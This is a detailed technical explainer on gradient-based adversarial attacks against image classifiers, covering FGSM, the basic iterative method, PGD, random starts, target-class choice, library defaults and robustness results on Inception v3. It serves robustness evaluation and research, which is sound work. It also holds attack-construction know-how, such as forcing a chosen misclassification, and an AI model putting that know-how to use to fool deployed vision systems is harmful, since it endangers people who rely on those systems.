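The sign also makes the step size easier to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using it. Gradient size varies a lot between models and images. When a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.0001, and the gradient at the pixels is usually also tiny. A step proportional to the gradient would then hardly change the image, but the signed step still changes every pixel value by α unless the gradient for that value is exactly zero.

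Steepest ascent only guarantees the best next step, which may not be part of the best path. At (1, 1) in the example, the gradient is (1.25, 0.25), so raising b helps little. The signed step still raises b as much as a, and the method has to undo that increase later. Steps proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the larger of the two changes is always 1, would reach a gain of 10.5 after five iterations, slightly more than the 10 from signed steps.

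### Projected gradient descent and an earlier attack

Mądry and colleagues describe the iterative method as "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative of the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general technique for optimisation under constraints that takes a gradient step, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Here the constraints are a separate range for each pixel value, so the clip in step 4 produces the nearest allowed image by moving every value outside its range to the nearest end of that range.

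The projection depends on the norm used for the budget. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (1.5, 2). With a maximum-norm budget of 2.5, each component is clipped separately, which gives (2.5, 2.5). "PGD" can refer to attacks with several kinds of budget, while the basic iterative method as Kurakin and colleagues defined it uses the maximum norm.

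Attacks that combine repeated gradient steps with projection are older than FGSM. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used one against systems that sort inputs into legitimate and malicious, including detectors of malware in PDF files. Such a system computes a score g(x) and labels the input malicious if the score is zero or higher. The attack starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and lowers the score while staying within a distance d_max of x⁰. In its simplest form, each iteration computes

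x^m = x^{m−1} − t·∇g(x^{m−1}) / ‖∇g(x^{m−1})‖₂

and projects the result back if it is too far from x⁰. The step has length t however large the gradient is, so Biggio and colleagues had already separated the step size from the size of the gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4) and t = 1, their attack subtracts (0.6, 0.8), whereas a signed step would subtract (1, 1).

Biggio and colleagues left the distance measure open, since it should reflect the effort an attacker needs to change a sample. In spam filtering, for example, it could be the number of altered words. They also allowed further restrictions, such as letting some features of a PDF file only increase, because attackers can't easily remove content from it. Kurakin and colleagues' version is narrower, with one norm, signed steps and a fixed number of iterations, but it applies directly to an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

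Biggio and colleagues were also concerned that the descent could end in a region with no training data, where the classifier's score is more or less arbitrary. If the attacker is working from an imitation of the real classifier, fooling the imitation in such a region is weak evidence that the sample will fool the real one. They therefore added an optional term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones, though this makes the changes larger. The basic iterative method has no such term and uses a small ε to keep the image close to a real photograph.

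### Random starts

The basic iterative method always starts from the unmodified image, so it produces the same result every time if the model's computations are deterministic. Mądry and colleagues instead start from a random image within the budget, by adding a separate random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value. They then run the same iterations. Most people now mean this version when they write "PGD".

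A random start matters because the loss can have several peaks within the budget, and each run of gradient steps climbs only one of them. The two-pixel example has a second peak at (−4, 4), where the gain is only 8. The gradient there is (−1, 4), so the next step would push a further down and b further up, but clipping keeps both in place. Starting from the original image, the attack finds the higher peak. With very small steps, about 35% of random starting points lead to the lower one.

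In this example, a single random start does worse on average than starting from the original image. The benefit of random starts comes from running the attack several times and keeping the best result. The chance that five random starts all end at the lower peak is about 0.5%. Including one run from the original image ensures that the restarts cannot make the result worse.

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on real networks has many separate peaks of similar height. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no outliers with a much higher loss. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget. This suggests that a single start usually gets close to the highest loss a gradient attack can find.

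Small differences can still determine whether an image near a class boundary fools the model. The table shows Mądry and colleagues' results for an MNIST network they had trained to resist attack, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale.

| Iterations per run | Number of runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
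| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 iterations lowered the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or 280 of the 10,000 test images. Increasing a single run from 40 to 100 iterations lowered it by half as much and used an eighth of the computation.

Random starts also require more iterations. A value that starts at −ε needs 2ε/α iterations to reach the opposite edge. Forty steps of 0.01 add up to 0.4, but the range from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 wide. Even if the gradient never changes sign, a third of randomly started values are too far from the edge they are moving toward to reach it in 40 iterations. This may partly explain why 100 iterations worked better.

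### Rounding to whole pixel values

With α = 1 and a whole-number ε, every intermediate image in the original method has whole-number pixel values, so saving it as an 8-bit file loses nothing. Most other settings, or a random start, produce fractional values, which are rounded when the image is saved. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that this rounding can remove the change that fooled the model.

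The solution is to round the finished image to whole values on the 0–255 scale and classify it again. If ε is a whole number on that scale, rounding to the nearest value keeps each pixel value within ε of the original, because X − ε and X + ε are whole numbers too. If ε is 76.5, a change of 76.5 can round up to 77, so the code has to round towards the original instead. Converting the values directly to an integer type is risky because many programming languages drop the fraction. A value that should be 101 but is stored as 100.99999 then becomes 100, and a one-step change from 100 is lost.

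Rounding matters most at small budgets. At ε = 1, each pixel value can only fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. A change of 0.4, which is 40% of the budget, rounds to zero. At ε = 16, rounding shifts a value by at most 0.5, about 3% of the budget.

### Early stopping and keeping the best image

The original method runs for a fixed number of iterations and returns the last image, even if an earlier one was better. The loss does not always rise from one step to the next, because a fixed step can overshoot. In the two-pixel example, suppose a random start puts the attack at (1, 2.5), where the gain is 2.625. Both gradient entries are positive, so it moves to (2, 3.5), where the gain is 2.25 and both entries are negative. The next step takes it back to (1, 2.5), and it keeps alternating between the two points. If the model's prediction changes at a gain of 2.5, the attack succeeds after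 an even number of iterations and fails after an odd number.

Keeping the best image removes this dependence on when the loop ends. At each iteration, the code checks the prediction and the loss, and saves the image if it beats the best so far. For an untargeted attack, a misclassified image should replace a correctly classified one, and among misclassified images the one with the highest loss is best. The forward pass in step 2 already produces the numbers for this check, so it adds almost no computation. The last image needs one extra forward pass because the loop ends before the model has processed it.

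Keeping the best image still leaves the attack stuck in such a cycle. Reducing the step size to 0.25 frees it in this case, although the attack then climbs to the lower peak at (−4, 4). Some later attacks reduce the step size automatically when progress stalls.

Early stopping ends the attack on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This saves computation and gives the same success rate as checking every iteration and counting any misclassification. In a batch, each image needs its own stopping test, or the first success ends the attack on all the others. But early stopping leaves the image just past the class boundary, and Biggio and colleagues noted that a slight adjustment of the classifier's threshold defeats such a sample. They recommended aiming for a confident misclassification. An attacker who needs the image to fool a second model, or to work after being photographed, has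 the same reason to continue past the first misclassification.

### Errors in published descriptions

Several published formulas for these attacks are wrong or easy to misread. Some surveys print ε where the step size α belongs. With that error, the first step in the two-pixel example has size 4 and goes to (4, 4). The gradient there is (−1, −2), so the second step goes back to (0, 0). The attack keeps alternating between these two points, and no complete step raises the loss.

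The gradient has to be computed at the current image in each iteration, as in Kurakin and colleagues' version. Mądry and colleagues' formula for PGD updates xᵗ but writes the gradient for x, with no iteration number. Someone who reads x as the original image will use the same gradient at every step. If the attack starts from the original image, this produces the FGSM image once αT reaches ε and wastes the other T − 1 gradient computations.

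Papernot and colleagues' report leaves the sign out of the FGSM formula, even though Goodfellow and Kurakin co-wrote it. The formula then adds ε times the gradient, so ε no longer limits the change. Biggio and colleagues' algorithm stops when F(x^m) − F(x^{m−1}) falls below a small positive number, where F is the quantity the attack minimizes. Any successful step makes this difference negative, so the algorithm as printed would stop after its first success unless the two terms were reversed.

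In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) write that the original basic iterative method targets the least likely class, but only Kurakin and colleagues' separate least-likely-class method does that. They also name projection at each iteration as the main difference between PGD and the basic iterative method, just after explaining that the basic iterative method projects at each step too. They write that in the toolbox, the basic iterative method is PGD with a maximum-norm budget and no random start.

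### Default settings in attack libraries

The table compares the original settings at ε = 8 with the defaults in three Python libraries. The defaults for Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module come from their documentation, and those for Torchattacks' BIM and PGD attacks come from its source code. The last column, αT/ε, is the greatest total distance a pixel value can travel, in multiples of the budget ε.

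| Attack | ε (0–1 scale) | Step size | Iterations | Random start | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BIM | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | No | 1.25 |
| Foolbox BIM | Set by user | ε/5 | 10 | No | 2 |
| Foolbox PGD | Set by user | ε/30 | 40 | Yes | 1.33 |
| Toolbox BIM | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | No | 33 |
| Toolbox PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | No | 33 |
| Torchattacks BIM | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | No | 2.5 |
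| Torchattacks PGD | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | Yes | 2.5 |

Users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox have to set ε to match the scale of their data. For images scaled to 0–1, the default ε of 0.3 equals about 76 on the 0–255 scale, nearly five times the largest ε in most of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. That is normal for MNIST but far too large for photographs. The toolbox also accepts images on the 0–255 scale, where an ε of 0.3 is less than a third of a brightness step and rounding would erase the whole attack.

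The toolbox's steps are also large, at a third of the budget. When the attack starts from the original image, each pixel can take only seven values, unless clipping at 0 or 255 produces others. Even with a hundred iterations, the attack can't reach the values in between. MindSpore's library MindArmour has the same default ε and step size for its basic iterative method, but runs only 5 iterations.

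"PGD" also means different things in different libraries. With default settings, the toolbox's PGD has no random start and is the same attack as its BIM. Foolbox's PGD does start randomly, but it uses the relative step size and number of iterations from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, so a third of its starting positions are also too far from a given edge for the attack to reach it. Torchattacks' PGD can move a total of 2.5 budgets by default, enough to cross the full range. However, the usage example in its code sets α to 1/255, which halves that distance and makes the attack weaker than the default.

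If the user sets the number of BIM iterations to zero, Torchattacks calculates it with Kurakin and colleagues' rule. The rule assumes a step of 1/255, but the library applies it whatever the step size is. At ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5/255, the rule gives 10 iterations, which can change a value by at most 5/255, short of the 8/255 that ε allows. Both of the library's attacks return the last image, without stopping early or keeping the best one.

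Defaults change between versions of the same library. In version 2.3.0, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* included a basic iterative method with default settings of ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.05 and 10 iterations. By default, a binary search started from that ε and adjusted it together with the step size. Each run stopped at the first success. An old result from this attack may therefore describe the smallest successful change rather than accuracy at a fixed ε.

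The choice of label is another setting that is easy to overlook. If the user supplies no labels for an untargeted attack, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox pushes the image away from the class the model predicted. If that prediction was wrong, the attack may push the image towards the correct class. Inception v3 misclassifies about one clean photograph in five, so this can make a model look more accurate under attack than it is. Counting every initially misclassified image as an error avoids the problem. The toolbox uses predicted labels to prevent label leaking, in which an adversarially trained model uses the pattern of the attack to identify the true label, but Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks.

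Papernot and colleagues warn that high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was poorly implemented. They recommend reporting the library's version number and every setting. For the basic iterative method, that means ε and its scale, α, T, the labels, the starting point, the number of restarts, and whether the attack returned the last image or the best one.

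## Choosing which class to push towards

The same loop of signed steps and clipping can push an image away from one class or towards another. The user chooses the label in the loss and whether the attack raises or lowers that loss, and five such choices are common.

| Choice | Label in the loss | The attack … |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | The dataset's label | raises the loss |
| Away from the predicted class | The model's top class for the unmodified image | raises the loss |
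| Towards a random class | A wrong class drawn at random | lowers the loss |
| Towards the runner-up | The most probable wrong class | lowers the loss |
| Towards the least-likely class | The class with the lowest probability | lowers the loss |

Pushing away from the true label and pushing away from the predicted label produce the same attack on every image that the model classifies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label when testing with FGSM, because using the true label can cause label leaking.

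Code that picks a random target should exclude the correct class and draw the target once per image. If it draws a new target at every iteration, successive steps push the image towards different classes and partly cancel out.

### The least-likely-class method

Kurakin and colleagues define the target as

y_LL = argmin_y p(y|X)

which means the class y with the smallest probability. X is the unmodified image, so the target stays fixed for the whole run. Code that recomputed it from the current image would drop each target as soon as its probability rose above that of some other class.

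The attack tries to make log p(y_LL|X) as large as possible. This quantity is −J(X, y_LL), so the plus sign of the basic iterative method becomes a minus:

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N − α·sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_LL))}

The clipping, the step size of 1 and the number of iterations are the same as in the basic method. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) prints ε instead of α in this formula.

The one-step form takes a single step of size ε:

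X_adv = X − ε·sign(∇_X J(X, y_LL))

Kurakin and colleagues' tables list the one-step attack towards the least likely class as "step l.l." and the version with a random target as "step rnd." The least-likely-class attack takes no more computation than FGSM, since the forward pass needed for the gradient also shows which class is least likely.

Choosing the least likely class by its logit is safer than choosing it by its probability. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the logits much larger. On these networks, most softmax outputs are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. Many classes then tie for the lowest probability, and the code may return the first of them.

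Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely-class method because ImageNet has many similar classes. They thought untargeted attacks were good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten clearly different classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can produce what they call "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a mistake more like labelling a dog as an airplane.

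They did not count how often untargeted attacks end in a similar class, but Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) later measured something close to this in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They started with 19,025 validation photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, and collected 289,244 cases in which an adversarial example made on one network also fooled another. In 71% of these cases, the wrong class was already among the top five classes for the original photograph.

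When the photograph showed a canine, the wrong answer was another canine 84.6% of the time. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a random wrong class would be another canine about 13% of the time. Cats and their relatives have only 13 classes, and the wrong answer stayed within that group 51.3% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

These figures are for images that fooled a second network at a large budget of 38, so the shares could be different for a white-box attack with a budget of 8. They still suggest that Kurakin and colleagues were right to worry that an attack might only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

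### How the label changes the direction

The formula for the loss gradient explains why untargeted attacks tend to end in similar classes. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

J(X, y) = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is the probability p_k. The first term contributes −1 for the labelled class and nothing for the others. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

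∇_X J(X, y) = Σ_k (p_k − 1[k = y])·∇_X z_k

where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the same gradient can take another form:

∇_X J(X, y) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k·(∇_X z_k − ∇_X z_y)

Each bracketed term is the direction that raises the score of class k relative to the labelled class. An untargeted attack therefore follows the sum of these directions over all the wrong classes, weighted by the model's probability for each class.

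Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a husky probabilities of 0.999 for husky, 0.000999 for malamute and 0.000001 for airplane. The table shows the weight of each logit's gradient in the attack's direction. For the two targeted attacks, the signs already include the minus sign in the update.

| Logit | Away from husky | Towards malamute | Towards airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | −0.001 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
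| Malamute | +0.000999 | +0.999001 | −0.000999 |
| Airplane | +0.000001 | −0.000001 | +0.999999 |

The untargeted attack moves away from husky mostly by moving towards malamute, the runner-up, which has 999 times the weight of airplane. The first two columns are almost proportional, so the untargeted attack and the attack targeting malamute begin in nearly the same direction, though the untargeted gradient is about a thousand times smaller. Targeting airplane gives a gradient of ordinary size in a different direction.

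Taking the sign then discards the gradient's size. Suppose that increasing a pixel value by one unit raises the husky logit by 0.5, the malamute logit by 0.9 and the airplane logit by 0.2. For the untargeted attack, the combined gradient at this pixel is about +0.0004, so the step brightens the pixel by α. For the attack that targets airplane, the combined gradient is about −0.3, so the step darkens the pixel by α. Both steps have the same length unless the computer rounds the tiny gradient to zero.

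The weights change as the attack proceeds. In an untargeted attack, a wrong class that gains probability also gains weight in the next step, so an early lead tends to grow. In a targeted attack, the gradient shrinks as the target becomes likely. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is −1 + p_t, which is close to −1 at the start and −0.01 once the target's probability, p_t, reaches 0.99.

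Zhao and colleagues wanted images that would also fool other models, so they replaced the cross-entropy with the loss −z_t, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit z_t is always −1. The new loss also changes the gradient's direction, because it raises the target's score without lowering its rivals' scores. The change in direction affects even an attack that uses only signs, for which a shrinking gradient would not matter by itself.

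With only two classes, both methods change a correctly classified image in the same way. Moving away from the true class y uses the gradient p_t·(∇_X z_t − ∇_X z_y), and moving towards the other class t uses p_y·(∇_X z_t − ∇_X z_y). These have the same signs because p_t and p_y are both positive. If the model has misclassified the image, the least-likely class is the correct one, so the least-likely-class attack corrects the prediction.

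### How much harder a distant target is

Carlini and Wagner compared target classes on Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For each image, they tried different values of ε and recorded the smallest that produced the target class, both for FGSM and for the iterative method, which they call iterative gradient sign. The iterative method used a fixed step of 1/256 on the 0–1 scale. An attack failed only if no ε worked. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the mean maximum-norm change among the successes.

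| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least-likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's own attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

A single step can easily make the network misclassify an image, but it almost never produces a particular wrong class, however large the step, whereas the iterative method nearly always does. On the 0–255 scale, the iterative method's mean change is roughly 1 for an untargeted attack, 3 for an intermediate target and 8 for the most distant target. The most distant target therefore needs a change several times larger than an untargeted attack does. The exact ratio is uncertain because the untargeted figure, 0.004 on a 0–1 scale, is a single step of 1/256, the smallest change the iterative method could have found.

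The 98% counts every image that reached the target at some ε, so it is not a success rate at any fixed budget. Because the mean ε was about 8, an attack limited to ε = 4 would probably have failed on many of those images.

According to the paper's text, Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest and hardest cases on ImageNet by sampling 100 random target classes. The "untargeted" column may therefore show the easiest of those 100 classes, and the "least likely" column may show the hardest of them instead of the class with the lowest probability.

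Their results on smaller datasets avoid this problem because, with ten classes, they could try all nine wrong ones. FGSM reached the hardest class for none of the MNIST images and 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the iterative method reached it every time. On CIFAR-10, the iterative method needed a mean change of 0.0078 for the easiest class, 0.014 for a random one and 0.023 for the hardest. On MNIST, it needed 0.14 for the easiest class and 0.26 for the hardest, which is less than twice as much.

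The iterative formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper is unsuitable for reproducing the comparison because it clips each step instead of the total change. Clipping each step has no effect when α is smaller than ε.

### Whether the least-likely class is the hardest

The probability of a class depends on how far its logit lies below the top one. In the husky example, malamute trails by 6.9 and airplane by 13.8. The attack also depends on how quickly small changes to the pixels can close that gap. If the logits were linear in the image, a signed step of size ε would narrow the gap between target t and correct class y by ε times

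S_t = Σ_i |∂(z_t − z_y)/∂X_i|

so the target would need a budget of roughly (z_y − z_t)/S_t. This is the distance that DeepFool estimates for each class, with the maximum norm in place of the Euclidean one. If S_t is 3.45 for malamute and 13.8 for airplane, malamute needs a budget of 2 and airplane only 1. The least-likely class would then be the easier target.

Such a reversal is plausible. The logits for two breeds of sled dog probably depend on many of the same features, so their gradients partly cancel in the difference, and the gap closes slowly. Experiments are needed to determine how often this outweighs the larger starting gap.

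Lower-ranked classes are, on average, harder to use as targets. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, gave every image a target of the same rank and tested whether the altered image made another network predict that target. Their most successful attack worked on 38.0% of the images when the target was the second-ranked class, 21.1% for the 10th, 11.2% for the 100th, 5.1% for the 500th and 1.7% for the 1,000th. The success rates of their other three attacks also fell steadily for lower-ranked targets.

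*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found a much smaller difference, because its attack was strong enough to succeed almost every time. The attack builds images on a set of substitute models and adjusts them based on the attacked model's answers. On 100 images, it always reached the runner-up class and the preset targets of a standard test set, and it reached the least-likely class 97% of the time. The mean number of queries rose from 1.02 for the runner-up to 2.20 for the least-likely class.

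Both studies attacked models without using their gradients. The evidence on white-box attacks is mostly about particular pairs of classes, and it shows that rank or resemblance doesn't fully explain which targets are easy to reach. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), a multi-step attack turned handwritten 9s into 7s 94.4% of the time, but 7s into 9s only 20.8% of the time. Resemblance alone can't explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which changed a few pixels by large amounts, found that 1 was the hardest digit to reach, averaged over all starting digits.

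Photographs show a similar pattern. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that draws scratches on images. Photographs of deer were the easiest to push into another class, yet deer was among the classes that took the most queries to reach. Classes more similar to the original tended to be easier targets, but distance in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes, did not fully explain the differences in difficulty.

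Some classes seem to be difficult targets for almost any image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% of the time when it was "road". The rate for "road" was similarly low on two other networks. The paper's explanation is that models recognise some classes by features such as colour, which small changes can't easily imitate.

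The least-likely class is a hard target on average, but it isn't guaranteed to be the hardest for a given image. Testing the worst case requires trying many classes and keeping the hardest, as Carlini and Wagner did with MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet that means up to 999 attacks per image, so using only the least-likely class is a substitute that takes much less computation.

### Testing several nearby classes

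Someone measuring robustness usually needs to find the wrong class that is easiest to reach. A classifier is robust on an image only if the attack can't reach any wrong class within the perturbation budget, so failing to turn a husky into an airplane doesn't show that the attack couldn't have turned it into a malamute. The untargeted loss can push the image towards a class that isn't the easiest to reach, even though it seems the natural choice for this purpose.

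Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. In a version with simple numbers, the attacker may change the input by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1. The scores of the two wrong classes, relative to the correct one, are

class 1: −1 + 0.8δ  class 2: −1 − 1.2δ

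The attack succeeds if either number becomes positive. Class 1's number never rises above −0.2, but class 2's reaches +0.2 at δ = −1. An untargeted attack that raises the larger of the two numbers moves away from δ = −1 whenever it starts at a positive δ, because class 1 has the larger number there. It stops at δ = 1 with the image still correctly classified. Running this attack from two random starts finds the adversarial example 75% of the time, while running one targeted attack towards each class always finds it.

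Gowal and colleagues call the second strategy MultiTargeted. Each restart uses a new target class t and raises z_t − z_y, the difference between the target's logit and the correct class's logit. When there are too many classes to try them all, the attack uses only the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

For a linear model, MultiTargeted provably finds the best possible attack once it has tried every wrong class, because each difference z_t − z_y is linear and has no separate peaks to get stuck on. The untargeted loss combines these functions and can have several peaks. In a million random linear problems with three classes, an untargeted attack with two restarts found 96.2% of the possible successes. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, it found 92.4%. The second figure is more relevant to robust models, which leave few classes within reach.

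Deep networks are not linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and the experimental results are mixed. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with carefully tuned PGD, allowing both attacks the same number of gradients per image: 180,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted was slightly stronger, leaving an accuracy of 44.05% against PGD's 44.51%. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, untargeted PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% against MultiTargeted's 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model behaves much less linearly around the test images, so extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

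The choice of target can also change whether one defence looks better than another. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet models at ε = 16, one with extra layers for removing noise. That model had looked more robust in earlier tests with random targets. The two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted, but regular PGD still showed a difference. MultiTargeted beat regular PGD on both models with as few as two targets per image.

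AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, uses the same idea. Two of its attacks aim in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. One of them is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the loss

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_{π₁} − (z_{π₃} + z_{π₄})/2)

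where z_{π₁}, z_{π₃} and z_{π₄} are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The top of the fraction is the gap that the attack has to close. The bottom adjusts for scale, so a model can't weaken the attack merely by multiplying all its logits by 100. The formula requires at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared this attack with its untargeted version on 36 combinations of model and budget from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version lowered accuracy more in 35 of them. The difference was often two or three percentage points, but one CIFAR-10 model had 48.4% accuracy under the untargeted version and 35.9% under the targeted one. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, as in Gowal and colleagues' experiment.

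The comparison was not quite equal because the targeted attack made nine runs per image and the untargeted attack made five. At AutoAttack's 100 iterations per run, that means 900 gradients against 500. The extra computation may explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not a drop of 12 points.

These choices affect many published results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, including the least likely, but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet.

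A test should not use only nearby targets. Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class attack left the undefended Inception v3 with fewer correct predictions than the basic iterative method did at every budget from 2 to 16, even though its target was much further away. An evaluation can run an untargeted attack, several nearby targets and the least-likely class, then count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Adding an attack then cannot raise the measured accuracy.

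### Misclassified, or classified as the target

A targeted attack has two success rates. Suppose it alters 100 correctly classified photographs to push each towards its least-likely class. The model then classifies 60 as the target class, 35 as some other wrong class and 5 correctly. The attack reaches its target 60% of the time and causes an error 95% of the time.

With a single step, an attack can cause errors far more often than it reaches the chosen class. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the one-step least-likely-class method lowered Inception v3's accuracy from 78.4% to about 30%, yet Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack almost never reached a chosen class on the same type of network. In the first experiment, the network probably assigned most of the misclassified images to classes other than the target. Kurakin and colleagues' report that the iterative version is misclassified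 "in more than 99% of the cases" also counts all errors, so it can't be compared with Carlini and Wagner's 98%.

The gap is also wide when the images are tested on a different model. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, one team used ten iterations to make targeted images on single models, then tested them on others. The images lowered the other models' accuracy but almost never made them predict the target class.

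A targeted attack can miss its target class but land in a similar one. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attack that adds a few straight black lines to a photograph. The paper notes informally that the attack often missed its random target but ended in a related class, such as barn spider instead of tarantula. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) proposes counting a targeted attack as successful if the prediction is similar enough to the target in meaning or appearance. This is reasonable if any spider would serve the attacker's purpose, but it makes the result depend on the choice of similarity threshold.

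If success is measured by how often the model predicts the target class, a run should stop when the model makes that prediction. Code that stops at the first wrong prediction will often end the run at some other class, which lowers the measured target rate even when more iterations would have reached the target. If the model never predicts the target, the image to keep is the one with the lowest loss for that target.

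The purpose of the test determines which rate to report. For robust accuracy, every error counts, whatever the attack's target. If the concern is that someone could force a particular outcome, such as making a system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, only the target rate measures that risk, and the attack should target that outcome instead of the least-likely class. The least-likely class suits a demonstration that needs a conspicuous mistake, or a demanding test of a targeted attack when no particular class matters.

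For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Ozbulak and colleagues recommend looking at which wrong classes the images end up in. Alongside the error rate, a tester can report the share of misclassified images that end up outside their original group of classes, such as the canines. That share may differ greatly between two attacks with the same error rate.

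## How often the attacks fool a model whose weights are known

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM and both iterative attacks on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and budgets ε from 2 to 128. The network had no defence, and the attacks had full access to its weights. At ε = 128 the iteration rule gives 132 steps, so each iterative attack needed 6.6 million gradients at that budget.

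FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budget, ε = 2, and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then changed little up to ε = 32, before slowly falling to almost zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this later fall to noise. A single step of size 128 can also make the subject unrecognisable to people, so errors at that budget are poor evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

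The iterative attacks made finer changes, which did not always use the whole budget. At budgets below about ε = 48, the basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM, but it stopped improving as the budget grew. Even at small budgets, the least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly.

The companion paper by Kurakin and colleagues gives exact figures for an undefended Inception v3. Each cell below shows top-1 accuracy, then top-5 accuracy, in per cent.

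| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | 78.4 / 94.0 | 30.8 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 55.6 | 27.2 / 55.1 | 29.5 / 57.2 |
| Basic iterative | 78.3 / 94.1 | 31.4 / 43.1 | 28.1 / 34.8 | 26.4 / 30.2 | 25.9 / 28.8 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3 / 94.1 | 23.3 / 49.3 | 5.5 / 18.8 | 1.8 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.4 |

For FGSM, the paper gives only a range of top-1 error, 63% to 69% (31% to 37% accuracy), for budgets from 2 to 32.

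The least-likely-class method turned 70% of the model's correct predictions into wrong ones at ε = 2, 93% at ε = 4 and 99% at ε = 16. The basic iterative method did so for 60%, 64% and 67% at the same values of ε. These percentages assume that neither attack corrected a wrong prediction.

### A quarter of the photographs stayed correct

The basic iterative method should have fooled the model more often. Whenever the least-likely-class method causes an error, a successful untargeted change exists within the same budget. At ε = 16, the model still classified 25.9% of the photographs correctly after the basic iterative attack, but only 0.7% after the least-likely-class attack. So for at least 25.2% of the photographs, or 12,600 of them, the basic iterative method missed a successful change that the least-likely-class method found. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error of these percentages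 is at most about 0.2 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

Computing extra gradients also helped very little. At ε = 2 and 4, a single step towards the least-likely class lowered accuracy slightly more than the basic iterative method did. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method took 20 steps and lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points more than the single step.

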